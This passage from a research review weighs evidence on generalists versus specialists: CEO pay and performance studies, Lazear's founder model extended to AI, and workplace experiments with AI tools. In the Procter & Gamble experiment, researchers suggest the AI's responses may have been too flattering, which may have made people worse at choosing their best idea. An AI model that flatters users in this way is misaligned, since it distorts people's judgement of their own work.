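The companies' own framing may also have mattered, since companies that had posted more problems in the past were slightly more likely to get a new one solved. Lakhani and colleagues suggest that those companies' scientists may have learned to choose problems better or to state them more clearly. InnoCentive's program managers probably did the work most like that of a generalist framer. They helped companies in industries from aerospace to pharmaceuticals write problem statements that scientists in other fields could understand. Neither study measured how much difference the program managers made.

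## Pay and performance of generalist chief executives

Like InnoCentive's program managers, chief executives spend much of their time deciding which problems other people should solve. They are easier to study because listed American companies must publish their chief executives' pay, and databases record many of the executives' earlier jobs. If broad experience makes people better at choosing problems, companies might pay extra for it.

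Companies seem to pay more for generalist chief executives. *Generalists versus Specialists* (Custódio, Ferreira and Matos, 2013) covers the chief executives of companies in the S&P 1,500, a list of large, medium-sized and small American companies, from 1993 to 2007. Generalists earned 19 percent more than otherwise similar specialists, a difference of nearly a million dollars a year.

### The general ability index

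Custódio and colleagues collected the résumés of 4,451 chief executives, covering about 32,500 past positions. They measured five features of each career and combined them into a "general ability index".

| Feature of the career | Weight in the index | Extra pay associated with the feature on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Number of positions | 0.268 | 2% for each |
| Number of companies | 0.312 | 6% for each |
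| Number of industries | 0.309 | 6% for each |
| Has been chief executive of another company | 0.218 | 15% |
| Has worked for a conglomerate (a company with several lines of business) | 0.153 | 12% |

The researchers first expressed each feature as the number of standard deviations above or below its average. They then weighted the features using principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding what several measures have in common. The average score is 0, and chief executives who score above the median for the year count as generalists.

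The threshold for counting as a generalist is low, because the median chief executive had worked at only one listed company. An executive who had held five positions at two listed companies in different industries, one of them a conglomerate, and had never run a company would score about 0. That is above the median of −0.18, so she would count as a generalist. At the high end, Michael H. Jordan scored 5.9 after senior jobs at PepsiCo, Westinghouse, the broadcaster CBS and Electronic Data Systems.

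The index leaves out jobs outside listed companies, so ten years in a hospital or the army would add nothing to a chief executive's score. It also counts five jobs in finance the same as one job in each of five departments.

### When companies pay more for breadth

On average, generalists made $5.7 million a year and specialists $3.4 million. But generalists tended to run larger companies and were more likely to have an MBA. Accounting for these and other differences reduced the gap to 19 percent, or about $850,000.

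Some companies may pay well and also happen to hire generalists. To check this, Custódio and colleagues compared each company only with itself in other years, a method called "fixed effects", and the premium fell to about 14 percent. They then compared each chief executive's pay in years when she counted as a generalist with her pay in years when she counted as a specialist, and found a premium of about 11 percent. This rules out explanations based on traits that never change, such as innate talent. But her generalist score can rise because she has moved to another company, and people rarely move for less money, so part of this premium may come from the move itself.

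The premium was clearest when a company hired from outside. This test counted only chief executives with scores in the top quarter as generalists. Replacing a specialist with a generalist from outside was associated with pay about 27 percent higher, or $1.2 million a year, than when the chief executive did not change. When a company replaced a specialist by promoting a generalist from within, the increase was about 10 percent, too small to distinguish from chance.

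The premium for new chief executives also depended on the situation they were hired to handle.

| Situation | Premium in this situation | Premium in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Company less profitable than is typical for its industry, two years running | 23% | 13% |
| Company making many acquisitions | 23% | 15% |
| Industry whose sales growth is far above average, compared with one far below | 44% | 6% (could be chance) |

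Custódio and colleagues treat differences in the logarithm of pay as percentage differences. This is nearly right for small differences but understates large ones, so their figure of 44 percent is closer to 55 percent.

The last row seems to conflict with the study of mathematicians after the Soviet collapse, in which specialists improved relative to generalists in the fields that sped up most. But a mathematician had to master the new results herself to produce good work, while a chief executive whose industry is changing can hire people who understand the changes. The study of mathematicians also measured output, while the study of chief executives measured pay.

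### What the premium pays for

Companies may pay generalists more because they do the job better, or because they could easily find another job. Suppose two candidates would run a company equally well, but one has skills that several industries want and the other has skills that are useful only in this company. The first can ask for more because she has better outside offers. This mobility may even harm shareholders. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Generalist and Specialist CEOs Compare in the Eyes of Independent Directors* (2021) mentions research on the risk that generalists' readiness to change jobs leads them to favor short-term investments over better long-term ones.

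Custódio and colleagues found no significant relationship between the index and a company's profit margin, return on equity, stock return or market value relative to its assets. But the test could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit, so this is weak evidence that generalists are no better at choosing what a company should do. The average company in the sample had sales of $4.4 billion, which at the average profit margin of about 4 percent would yield roughly $180 million a year. A generalist could therefore earn back her pay premium by raising profit by half a percent, an effect far too small to show up in these data.

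The researchers also tested whether the index simply identifies talented people. They reasoned that if it did, a chief executive's score in 2007 should predict her pay in the 1990s. They report that the relationship was not statistically significant, but it only narrowly missed the usual threshold. A score one standard deviation higher went with about 8 percent higher pay in that test, compared with 12 percent in the main analysis, so talent remains a plausible part of the explanation.

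Risk may also explain part of the pay premium, because generalists receive more of their pay in shares and options, whose value can fall. When Custódio and colleagues accounted for the share of pay that came as shares and options, the pay gain from scoring one standard deviation higher on the index dropped from 12 percent to 7 percent.

*CEO Expertise and the Design of Compensation Contracts* (Liu, Shi and Wei, 2021) offers a reason for paying generalists this way. In the economic theory it draws on, candidates know more about their own ability than the board does and are tempted to exaggerate it. Generalists are tempted more because their outside offers give them more bargaining power. The board responds by tying their pay more closely to results, so that those who exaggerate stand to lose by it.

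Liu and colleagues tested the prediction about pay on 5,650 chief executives between 1992 and 2016. They measured how much a chief executive's wealth changed when the company's stock price moved by 1 percent. Comparing the same people over time, they found that this sensitivity was about 7 percent higher for each extra standard deviation on the index. The link was stronger for executives whom the labor market had known for less time, as the theory predicts. But they did not measure exaggeration, so the study is not evidence that generalists overstate their ability.

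### What happens when a chief executive dies

Company performance is weak evidence of whether generalist chief executives are good for shareholders, because companies choose whom they hire. If struggling companies tend to hire generalists, generalists will look worse than they are. In *Are Generalists Beneficial to Corporate Shareholders?*, Betzer, Lee and colleagues (2020) got around this problem by studying departures unrelated to company performance, including 164 sudden deaths of senior executives, 101 of them chief executives.

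When a chief executive died suddenly, the company's stock return was 2.3 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation in the executive's score on the general ability index. Betzer and colleagues found a similar pattern in 345 other departures. Companies also tended to perform worse afterward when the successor was less of a generalist than the predecessor. After sudden deaths, stock prices rose when the successor was a generalist, mainly at small companies and those in rural areas, which found it harder to replace a generalist.

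This is the best evidence that generalist chief executives are worth having, because nobody chooses when a sudden death will happen. But a stock price reflects what investors expect, and investors may share boards' liking for an impressive résumé. The careers of the executives who died were also not random. Betzer and colleagues accounted for education and the age at which people first became chief executive, but people who move between top jobs may still be unusually capable in ways that have little to do with breadth.

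In an earlier version of the paper, Betzer, Ibel and colleagues found that generalists were worth most to companies with poor growth prospects and difficult tasks. This fits the higher premium at struggling companies better than the very high premium in fast-growing industries. By contrast, a study of listed companies in Portugal and Spain, also called *Generalists versus Specialists*, found that companies whose chief executives were more generalist performed worse, though less so during the sovereign debt crisis.

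### Patents under generalists

Patents are closer than profits to the benefit that proponents of generalists have in mind, because chief executives influence which research a company pursues. Custódio, Ferreira and Matos (2019), in *Do General Managerial Skills Spur Innovation?*, examined 2,005 chief executives at 1,464 companies between 1993 and 2003. Chief executives who scored one standard deviation higher on the index ran companies with 7 to 19 percent more patents, depending on the method, and 6 to 16 percent more citations to those patents. The association was about three times as strong for patents based mostly on knowledge new to the company as for patents that refined its existing knowledge.

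Custódio and colleagues first tested whether breadth causes innovation by comparing the same chief executive at the same company over time. Her score might rise, for example, when she joined another company's board. Patents rose along with the score, but chief executives of innovative companies may also get more invitations to join boards.

They therefore turned to non-compete agreements, contracts that stop employees from leaving for a competitor. Some American states enforce these strictly, while others, such as California, do not. A manager in a strict state may have to leave her industry to change jobs, so she is likely to end up with a broader career. They used the strictness of the states where managers had worked to predict how broad their careers were, and found that greater predicted breadth went with more patents. An increase of 0.16 standard deviations in breadth led to 17 percent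 more patents.

That estimate is suspiciously large. At the same rate, a full standard deviation increase in the index would more than double a company's patents, whereas the other methods gave increases of 7 to 19 percent. Custódio and colleagues attribute the difference to the index being an imperfect measure of breadth, which makes the other estimates too low. But this would explain the whole difference only if most of the variation in the index were error. If it isn't, the laws must be related to patents in some way other than through breadth. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't show what would happen if a company chose a generalist instead of a specialist.

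Even if breadth leads to more patents, the reason may not be that it helps people see problems better. The paper gives two explanations, with some evidence for each. One is that generalists bring in knowledge from elsewhere. After a chief executive joined another company's board, the two companies' patents became about 10 percent more similar in the technologies they covered. This supports premise 4, that generalists frame problems better, at least if framing includes spotting useful ideas elsewhere.

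The other explanation is that generalists are more willing to take risks because they would soon find another job if a project failed. In a sample of 125 chief executives forced out of their jobs, generalists took 8 months on average to find a new position of any kind, and specialists took 20. If this is why generalists innovate more, a company might get the same benefit by promising a specialist that she won't lose her job over a failed project. But the difference in search time was mostly in non-executive positions, such as board seats. Generalists took 14 months to find another executive job, only slightly less than the 16 months for specialists.

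### When breadth goes too far

Mueller, Georgakakis and colleagues (2020), in *The curse of extremes*, argue that breadth raises pay only up to a point. They studied 197 chief executives appointed between 2007 and 2013 at large listed companies in Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and looked at pay in the first full year. Their measure of breadth takes account of how long people stayed in each place:

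breadth = 1 − (sum of the squared shares of a career spent in each company or industry)

The score adds the results of the same calculation for companies and for industries. Someone who has spent her whole career at one company scores 0, while someone who has split it equally between two companies in different industries scores 0.5 on each part, for a total of 1.

Pay rose with breadth up to a score of about 0.71 and then fell. An executive who spent 77 percent of her career at one company and the rest at another in a different industry would score about that much. The best-paid career in this study was therefore mostly specialized, with one substantial period in another industry. However, the peak could lie anywhere between 0.39 and 0.94.

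Chief executives whose breadth was one standard deviation below average earned 30 percent less than those of average breadth, and those one standard deviation above average earned 10 percent less. In industries where many companies competed, very broad chief executives had no pay penalty. At companies whose performance had been declining, the penalty for narrowness grew to 39 percent and the penalty for great breadth grew to 18 percent, although Mueller and colleagues had expected the penalty for great breadth to shrink.

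The two pay studies conflict less than they seem to. When Custódio and colleagues divide chief executives at the median, they put moderate and extreme generalists in the same group. That group could earn more on average even if the broadest generalists earned less than the moderate ones. Mueller and colleagues also accounted separately for earlier experience as a chief executive elsewhere, which is part of the general ability index and one of its best-paid features. But they found no overall tendency for pay to rise with breadth, so the American premium may not apply everywhere.

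### Why specialized MBA graduates got worse offers

Breadth can also bring higher pay much earlier in a career. *The Specialist Discount* (Merluzzi and Phillips, 2016) studied graduates of a leading American business school who went into investment banking. It counted students as specialists if they had worked at an investment bank before school, concentrated in finance and interned in investment banking, according to the World Economic Forum's *Generalists or specialists* (2016). A generalist might have started in advertising, concentrated in finance and interned at a consulting firm before joining a bank.

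Specialists were less likely than generalists to get more than one job offer, and they received smaller signing bonuses. Merluzzi told Nicole Torres in a Harvard Business Review interview that specialists sometimes earned up to $48,000 less. In a 2014 draft that measured specialization differently, Merluzzi and Phillips put the difference in bonuses at more than $20,000.

The financial crisis is unlikely to fully explain the disadvantage. The students in the draft graduated in 2008 and 2009, when a résumé full of investment banking may have impressed employers less than usual, but Miester's *For MBAs, it pays to be well-rounded* reports that the researchers found the same disadvantage in marketing and corporate finance.

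Merluzzi and Phillips expect specialists to do worse under three conditions. Employers must have a reliable sign that candidates are competent, such as admission to a demanding school. Candidates must have chosen the experiences on their résumés, so that employers can learn something about them from those choices. And specialists must be plentiful relative to demand. In such a market, an employer learns little from another year of finance, while success in a second field makes a candidate stand out. Merluzzi says in Tulane University's *It pays to be well rounded* (2015) that a focused résumé can still be an advantage where specialists are rare or employers know little about a candidate's abilities.

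This reasoning could favor generalists if AI makes technical competence common, as business schools made finance résumés common. But it could favor specialists if language models give everybody some breadth, as Goedecke argues, so that depth becomes rarer than breadth. It could also favor specialists if AI makes weak candidates' work look good, because employers would then have more trouble telling who is competent.

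The study does not support premise 5, that generalists need little depth of their own. The generalist in the example above had concentrated in finance too, so she had the expertise the bank wanted as well as another field.

### What a résumé doesn't show

Louis Gerstner's time at IBM is a good example of what a generalist might do for a company. When he took over in 1993, he had held 11 positions at 10 companies in 6 industries, including senior jobs at American Express and RJR Nabisco. His predecessor had spent his whole career at IBM. Gerstner decided that IBM was working on the wrong problems, so he stopped developing its own operating system, withdrew from selling desktop computers to consumers and concentrated on services for businesses.

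But the index also puts Michael Dell and John Mackey of Whole Foods Market among the most specialized tenth of chief executives, because each had spent his career at the company he founded. Both men must have been good at finding a problem worth solving. The index counts jobs, companies and industries, and none of these studies measured how well anyone framed a problem. Companies may pay generalists for other abilities, such as negotiating an acquisition or dealing with investors.

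The data also predate generative AI. The pay data in the original study end in 2007, and those of Liu and colleagues end in 2016. But chief executives have long been able to draw on other people's expertise, so in one respect they resemble a worker who gets technical knowledge from AI. The evidence from sudden deaths suggests that breadth can be valuable to someone in that position.

But a chief executive's experts can tell her that she is asking the wrong question, which an AI system may not do. She has usually spent decades in business, often in a single industry, so she probably has some specialist knowledge of her own. Her pay also reflects competition for a few very senior jobs, so it is weak evidence of what people would earn for breadth if millions could offer it.

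AI could even reduce the pay premium for generalist chief executives. Custódio and colleagues acknowledge in the patent study that general managerial skills might not be unique and that a company could get them from outsiders such as consultants. Language models may now provide those skills more cheaply.

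## Whether generalists make better founders

The data on chief executives can't show whether broader experience would have made Michael Dell or John Mackey a better founder. Founding a company tests problem selection more directly than running one does, because a founder has to decide what to sell, and to whom, before there is a company to run.

*Entrepreneurship* (Lazear, 2003) sets out the best-known theory about founders, that they are jacks-of-all-trades, competent in many skills but not necessarily excellent at any. Later researchers have tested whether such generalists are more likely to start companies and whether they do better once they have. There is far more support for the first claim than for the second.

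### Lazear's model

A founder needs several skills at once, such as making a product, selling it and keeping accounts. She can hire people to do most of this, but Lazear argued that she must know enough about each field to tell a good applicant from a bad one. An employee can get by with a single skill because somebody else has arranged for the others. With two skills, the model is:

employee's income = the larger of the two skills

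founder's income = λ × the smaller of the two skills

The multiplier λ (lambda) is the market value of a founder's talent. It has to be above 1, or nobody would gain by founding a company. Suppose λ is 1.5 and we compare two people with the same total skill.

| Person | Skills | Income as an employee | Income as a founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 10 and 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Generalist | 6 and 6 | 6 | 9 |

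The specialist takes a job and the generalist starts a company, but the specialist still earns more (10 against 9). The model therefore implies only that generalists have more to gain than specialists from working for themselves, not that they are more talented or better paid.

It also implies that somebody who plans to start a company has a reason to work on her weaker skills, while somebody who plans to stay employed should keep improving her strongest one. An extra point in the specialist's weaker skill would add 1.5 to her income as a founder and nothing to her wage.

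Lazear left creativity out of his model because he couldn't observe it, but he suggested treating more creative people as having a higher λ. The ability to find a good problem would presumably raise λ too. Breadth enters the model separately, by letting a founder judge and combine other people's work. The model doesn't make generalists better at finding problems, just as the model of Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb doesn't make them better at judging opportunities.

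### Who starts companies

Lazear tested his theory on graduates of Stanford's business school. In the late 1990s the school asked its alumni for their complete job histories, and about 40 percent replied, which gave him roughly 5,000 people and 27,000 jobs. He counted someone as a founder if she said she was among those who established the business, which was true of 6.6 percent of the jobs. To measure breadth, he counted the roles a person had held before starting each job, so someone who had worked in both sales and finance at one company had held two.

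| Earlier roles | Share of jobs in which the person was a founder |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 | 3% |
| 3 to 16 | 10% |
| More than 16 | 29% |

These raw figures exaggerate the effect of breadth. People had worked for an average of 15 years before a founding job and 9 before any other job, so founders had had more time to collect roles. But when Lazear controlled for age, sex and average time with each employer, one more role still raised the chance of founding by almost a percentage point. The number of roles also still mattered when he controlled for years of work experience.

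People had also worked for more employers before a founding job (4.2 on average) than before other jobs (2.8). Lazear's explanation is that people who have had more employers have usually held more roles. Among people who had held the same number of roles, those who had worked for more employers were less likely to become founders. The general ability index, by contrast, gives chief executives a higher score for each additional company they have worked for.

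Lazear also found that the number of earlier roles a person had held predicted becoming a senior general manager about as well as it predicted becoming a founder. His theory may therefore apply to anyone who has to coordinate specialists, including the generalist chief executives whom companies pay extra.

Stanford business graduates are an unusual group, so Wagner's *Testing Lazear's Jack-of-All-Trades View of Entrepreneurship with German Micro Data* (2002) tested the theory on a representative sample of about 33,600 working people in Germany, about 9 percent of whom were self-employed. Wagner estimated how likely a 40-year-old German man was to be self-employed, depending on how many kinds of professional training he had completed and how often he had changed profession.

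| Changes of profession | No training | One kind | Two kinds | Three kinds | Four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 9.4% | 12.6% | 14.8% | 15.5% |
| One | 7.6% | 11.6% | 15.3% | 17.7% | 18.6% |
| Two or more | 7.0% | 10.8% | 14.3% | 16.6% | 17.4% |

Training seems to matter most, but it is a doubtful measure of breadth. Wagner counted an apprenticeship and a master craftsman's certificate as two kinds of training. A baker with both would have more training in a single trade, and German law at the time required the certificate to run a bakery. Changing profession is better evidence of breadth. One change raised the probability by about two percentage points for a man with one kind of training, and further changes added nothing.

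Self-employment is also an imprecise measure of founding a company. Lazear excluded people such as a handyman who works alone, because they have no specialists to coordinate. *Are the self-employed really jacks-of-all-trades?* (Lechmann and Schnabel, 2011) found that self-employed Germans perform more tasks and need more skills than employees do. That supports Lazear's assumption about what the work requires, but people may learn those skills after they become self-employed.

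American data also leave it unclear whether founders gained their varied experience before starting their companies. Cho and Orazem (2014), in *Are nonprofit entrepreneurs also Jacks-of-all-trades?*, surveyed 5,416 graduates of Iowa State University. Business founders had worked in 2.22 occupations on average, 37 percent more than the 1.62 for employees. Nonprofit founders had worked in 2.06, which suggests that the pattern isn't only about making money. But the business founders were almost four years older than the employees, and the count covered every occupation since graduation. More than a quarter of the business founders had gone back to working for somebody else, so they may have worked in some of those occupations after starting their companies.

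The most serious challenge comes from *The Jack-of-All-Trades Entrepreneur* (Silva, 2006), which used a survey of Italian families that recorded people's working lives job by job. His sample included about 5,200 jobs, roughly a fifth of which involved self-employment or running a firm as a managing partner. When Silva compared different people, he found the same pattern as Lazear, with each additional earlier role associated with a 2.5 percentage point higher chance of being a founder in the next job.

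Silva then used fixed effects, which compare each person only with herself at other times, to test whether collecting roles turns people into founders. Silva did not find that people were more likely to found a business after adding a role than before. The estimated effect was −0.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from about −3.3 to +1.5, which excludes the 2.5 points from the first comparison. The total number of roles in a person's career, including those not yet held, did predict founding. Silva concluded that if being a jack-of-all-trades matters, it matters as an innate ability.

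This is a bigger problem for the advice people draw from Lazear's theory than for the theory itself. His model works equally well if people are born with balanced skills, but someone who rotates through departments to prepare for founding a company may gain nothing by it. The Italian data are not ideal for settling the matter, though. Most people had held only one or two roles, so there was little change to study, and they were recalling jobs from decades earlier. Memory errors distort the results more when a study relies on small changes within one person's career.

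Boredom might also lead people both to change jobs and to start companies. Psychologists have called a taste for changing jobs the "hobo syndrome". Åstebro and Thompson (2009), in *Entrepreneurs*, compare this explanation with Lazear's. Both predict that people with varied careers will start more companies, but they make different predictions about income. Varied experience should raise a founder's income if it is an investment in balanced skills, whereas people who enjoy variety for its own sake should be willing to give up income for it.

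Åstebro and Thompson surveyed 830 Canadian inventors who worked outside established organizations, along with 300 other Canadians. People who had worked in six or more occupational fields were 22 percentage points more likely to have owned a business than people who had worked in only one. But among those who had owned a business, household income was about 11 percent lower for people who had changed profession five or more times than for comparable people who had stayed in one profession. Among people who had never been founders, income was about 15 percent lower for those who had changed industry five or more times.

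The income figures fit the boredom explanation better than the investment one, but they are crude. They include a spouse's earnings, and about a quarter of the people surveyed gave no figure. Anyone who had ever owned a business counted as a founder, even if they had since taken a job. Low income may also lead to a more varied career, because a founder whose business fails often has to find a different line of work.

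### Whose companies do well

In Lazear's Stanford data, founders made up almost a quarter of the people earning millions of dollars a year and less than 5 percent of those in the lowest income bracket. But this compares founders with employees, so it doesn't show whether broad founders do better than narrow ones. Lazear had some evidence on that from 234 founders whose student records he could match to their later incomes. Neither the variety of their courses nor the evenness of their grades predicted the most they had ever earned.

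The best support for Lazear on income comes from an American survey that has followed the same people since 1979. In *If you are so smart, why aren't you an entrepreneur?*, Hartog, van Praag and van der Sluis (2009) used tests of verbal, mathematical, technical and clerical ability that these people took between the ages of 15 and 23, too early for a career or a failed business to have changed the scores much. The survey also measured social ability. Hartog and colleagues also compared each person's earnings from self-employment with their earnings as an employee.

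As Lazear's model predicts, people with more even scores earned more when they worked for themselves, but not when they were employees. General ability also had a payoff about 30 percent higher in self-employment than in a job. Yet Cho and Orazem note that balance had no effect in this research on who became a founder, contrary to what one would expect if people chose their work by comparing incomes, as Lazear assumed.

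Balanced test scores are also different from broad experience. A teenager who was equally good at mathematics and at getting along with people might spend her whole career in plumbing. She would have the balance that Hartog and colleagues measured, but most people would call her a specialist.

Studies that measure experience directly are less favorable to breadth. *Invention Quality and Entrepreneurial Earnings* (Åstebro and Yong, 2016) covers 770 inventors who each started a business to sell their own invention. Those who had worked in a variety of occupations or industries had better inventions, but those who had worked in fewer industries earned more. This is one of the few results that separate having a good idea from making money from it. It gives some support to premise 4, that generalists frame problems better than specialists, but it is evidence against their earning more as a result.

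In restaurants, one kind of experience can interfere with another. *Balancing the skill sets of founders* (Roberts, Negro and Swaminathan, 2013) compared the careers of the founders of 404 Toronto restaurants with ratings of the food. Founders who had spent more time in kitchens served better food. Experience of owning restaurants, which broadens a cook's skills, did not have the same benefit, and among founders who were also head chefs it was linked to worse food. The researchers advise founders with ownership experience not to keep working in the kitchen, according to Emory Business, a publication of their business school.

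A restaurant with worse food can still make more money if its owner has learned to negotiate a lease and control waste, so the study doesn't show that these founders made a mistake by broadening their skills. It does suggest that a founder cannot always add a second skill without weakening the first. The study's advice amounts to having the founder be a generalist and hire a specialist to cook.

*Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020), by far the largest study, favors founders who know their industry. It linked American government records on companies, workers and owners, covering more than 2.7 million founders whose companies went on to hire at least one person (NBER, *When It Comes to Entrepreneurs, Youth Isn't Everything*). Founders were 42 years old on average. Those behind the fastest-growing one in a thousand companies averaged 45, and the average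 was similar for technology companies and for companies in places known for startups.

Founders who had worked in the same specific industry as their new company were much more likely to succeed. Deep knowledge of the industry may have helped them choose problems that customers would pay to have solved. But they would also have had suppliers, customers and a reputation to draw on, and we can't tell from the correlation which of these mattered.

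This finding is compatible with Lazear's because he counted roles, whereas Azoulay and colleagues looked at industries. A woman who has cooked, bought supplies and managed staff, all in restaurants, has held several roles in one industry. She therefore has the kind of breadth associated with founding a company in the Stanford data and the kind of depth associated with success in the government records. She resembles Andrew Ng's recruiter in this respect. The evidence is much less encouraging for someone who has spent three years each in restaurants, insurance and software and then starts a company in a fourth industry.

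### If AI supplies the missing skill

Lazear's model predates generative AI, but it can be extended to show how AI might affect founders. The extension here is not Lazear's, and its numbers are invented. If AI can supply any skill at level 7 for almost nothing, and λ stays at 1.5, the specialist's skills rise from 10 and 2 to 10 and 7, and the generalist's from 6 and 6 to 7 and 7. Each now earns 1.5 × 7 = 10.5 as a founder, so the generalist no longer has an advantage.

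| Level at which AI supplies any skill | Specialist's income as a founder | Generalist's income as a founder |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 9 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

Every improvement in AI helps the specialist by raising her weaker skill. The generalist gains nothing until AI is better than she is, and by then the specialist has caught up. A generalist with 8 in both skills would stay ahead until AI reached level 8. With AI at level 7, she would earn 12 as a founder, compared with the specialist's 10.5. Breadth therefore keeps its value only where the person is better than AI at everything the business needs.

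Generalists might still start more companies. With AI at level 7, the specialist could earn 10 in a job and would gain only 0.5 by leaving to start a company, while the generalist could earn at most 7 in a job and would gain 3.5. A survey of such an economy would find that founders tended to be generalists, as Lazear's did, even though generalists were no better at founding companies.

The result also depends on Lazear's assumption that only a founder's weakest skill counts, which he acknowledged was extreme. If both skills count, and a founder earns λ times the square root of the product of the two skills, the specialist would earn about 6.7 before AI and the generalist 9. With AI at level 7, the specialist would earn about 12.5 and the generalist 10.5. The specialist would then earn more because neither founder has a serious weakness and the specialist still has one great strength. This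 is close to Sean Goedecke's argument that language models reward expertise.

AI could also greatly increase the number of people able to start a company. Lazear proved that the more unrelated skills a business requires, the fewer people will choose to found one. To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that people's level in each skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum. With λ at 1.5, a person will found a company only if each of her other skills is at least two-thirds as good as her best one, and the chance of this is one in three for each skill. If the business needs n skills, the share of people who would become founders is:

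(1 − 1/λ)ⁿ⁻¹

With five skills, this is 1 person in 81. If AI handles three of them well enough that they no longer hold anyone back, only two are left and the share rises to 1 in 3.

Many new founders would then compete with one another, which would reduce what founding pays. In Lazear's model, the economy needs a fixed number of companies, and λ adjusts until just enough people want to start them. If competition pushed λ down from 1.5 to 1.2, founders would earn 1.2 × 7 = 8.4. The specialist would keep her job at 10. The generalist would still start a company, because a job would pay her only 7, but she would earn less than the 9 she made before AI. She would avoid this loss if cheaper founding created room for many more companies. So far there is reason to doubt that it will, at least for apps, because the surge in new apps that Demirer and colleagues tracked from mid-2025 did not bring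 a rise in app use.

Good ideas become more valuable in this version of the model. Suppose an unusually good idea raises a founder's λ from 1.5 to 2. Without AI, it adds only 1 to the specialist's income as a founder, bringing it to 4, well below the 10 her job pays. With AI at level 7, the same idea adds 3.5 and brings her income to 14. For the generalist, who could already carry out her ideas, AI raises the value of a good idea only from 3 to 3.5. This supports premise 2, that cheap expert work makes finding problems more valuable, but the people who gain most are specialists who lacked the skills to carry out their ideas, such as the logistics dispatcher who can't program.

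All of this assumes that AI gives everyone the same level of skill. Lazear's founder needed breadth to judge the people she hired, and she may need it just as much to judge AI's output. If so, AI would not by itself raise someone's accounting ability from a 2 to a 7.

A trial in Kenya suggests that business owners differ in how much they gain from AI. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 small business owners and gave a randomly chosen group an AI mentor on WhatsApp. On average, the mentor had no measurable effect on business performance. Owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial did about 15 percent better with the mentor, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8 percent worse.

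The mentor ran on GPT-4, which is far weaker than today's models, and better advice might have reduced the struggling owners' losses. The trial also grouped owners by past results, not by how varied their experience was, and they already had businesses. It is therefore stronger evidence that AI can widen the gap between strong and weak owners than evidence about whether generalists or specialists will use it better.

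## Experiments in which AI supplies missing expertise

The extended version of Lazear's model assumed that AI raises anyone's weak skills to the same level. Premise 5 depends on a similar assumption, because generalists can work with little technical depth only if AI supplies the missing expertise in a form they can use. Researchers have tested this by asking people to do work that normally belongs to another department, with and without AI.

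### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company, usually starts developing a product with a very small team drawn from research and development (R&D) and the commercial side. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes an experiment there between May and July 2024. The researchers randomly assigned 791 professionals to work alone or in a pair made up of one R&D and one commercial employee. Some had a chat tool that ran on GPT-4 or, in July, GPT-4o.

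Each person or pair spent a day on a real problem from their own part of the business, such as baby care or grooming. Those using AI had an hour of training first. Expert judges then scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

| Who did the work | Quality compared with one person without AI | Approximate improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | +0.24 standard deviations | 6% |
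| One person with AI | +0.37 standard deviations | 10% |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 standard deviations | 10% |

People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it. Their small lead could be due to chance, and so could the improvement in pairs that were given AI.

When working alone without AI, R&D staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but with AI the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. Specialists using AI were therefore producing the balanced proposals one might expect from a generalist. But more technical proposals scored neither better nor worse than more commercial ones, so balance alone probably doesn't explain the rise in quality.

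The researchers also compared people who regularly developed products with people who seldom did. Pairs without AI did better than individuals only if at least one member had regular experience. An inexperienced person with AI did about as well as one of these more experienced pairs, which the researchers interpret as AI substituting for expertise. However, when people worked alone without AI, the two groups' average scores were almost identical (−0.01 and +0.01 standard deviations), so there was little missing expertise for AI to supply on this task.

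Participants also knew the company well, having worked there for 10 to 12 years on average, and they stayed within their own product lines. An engineer who has worked on diapers for a decade already knows much of what she needs to judge a marketing plan for diapers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI helps people do work from another department, but not that they can do it without deep knowledge.

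One result casts doubt on whether people should keep the job of choosing among ideas. Participants wrote down five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50 percent of the time, while people with AI did so only about 37 percent of the time. Random choice would succeed 20 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that AI's responses may have been too flattering, or that people understood ideas less well when AI had helped develop them. AI users still ended up with better ideas because all five were better to begin with.

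### Writing articles at IG

Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested people who were further from their own field. They ran their experiment at IG, a British online trading company whose web analysts write articles about investing for its website. The participants included 12 of these analysts and 26 marketing specialists, who understood roughly what the analysts did but had never written such articles. The other 40 were technologists, such as software developers and data scientists, with no background in marketing or writing.

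Each participant planned an article by choosing its structure, keywords and main points, then wrote it. The researchers randomly chose who could use IG's own AI tool, and IG executives scored the results from 1 to 5. The averages below come from *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) and *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026).

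| Group | Plan without AI | Plan with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technologists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

With AI, all three groups planned about equally well, and all did better than web analysts without it. The marketers also wrote about as well as the analysts, but the technologists did not. AI barely changed the quality of the technologists' articles, which scored 3.38 without it. (Harvard Business Review gives the two scores the other way around, but the difference is tiny either way.)

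AI cut the average writing time across the three groups from 87 minutes to 22. If the technologists sped up as much as the others, they produced articles of the same quality in about a quarter of the time. That might be enough for a company that only needs a passable article.

In *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, Candelon and Bojinov (2026), the latter one of the researchers, explain that the technologists went wrong by treating the articles like technical documentation, which should be short and direct. They cut phrases that sounded like marketing, shortened articles until they were less likely to rank well in search engines, and removed lines inviting readers to take the next step. One data scientist admitted not understanding the catchy openings that AI suggested and said, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'"

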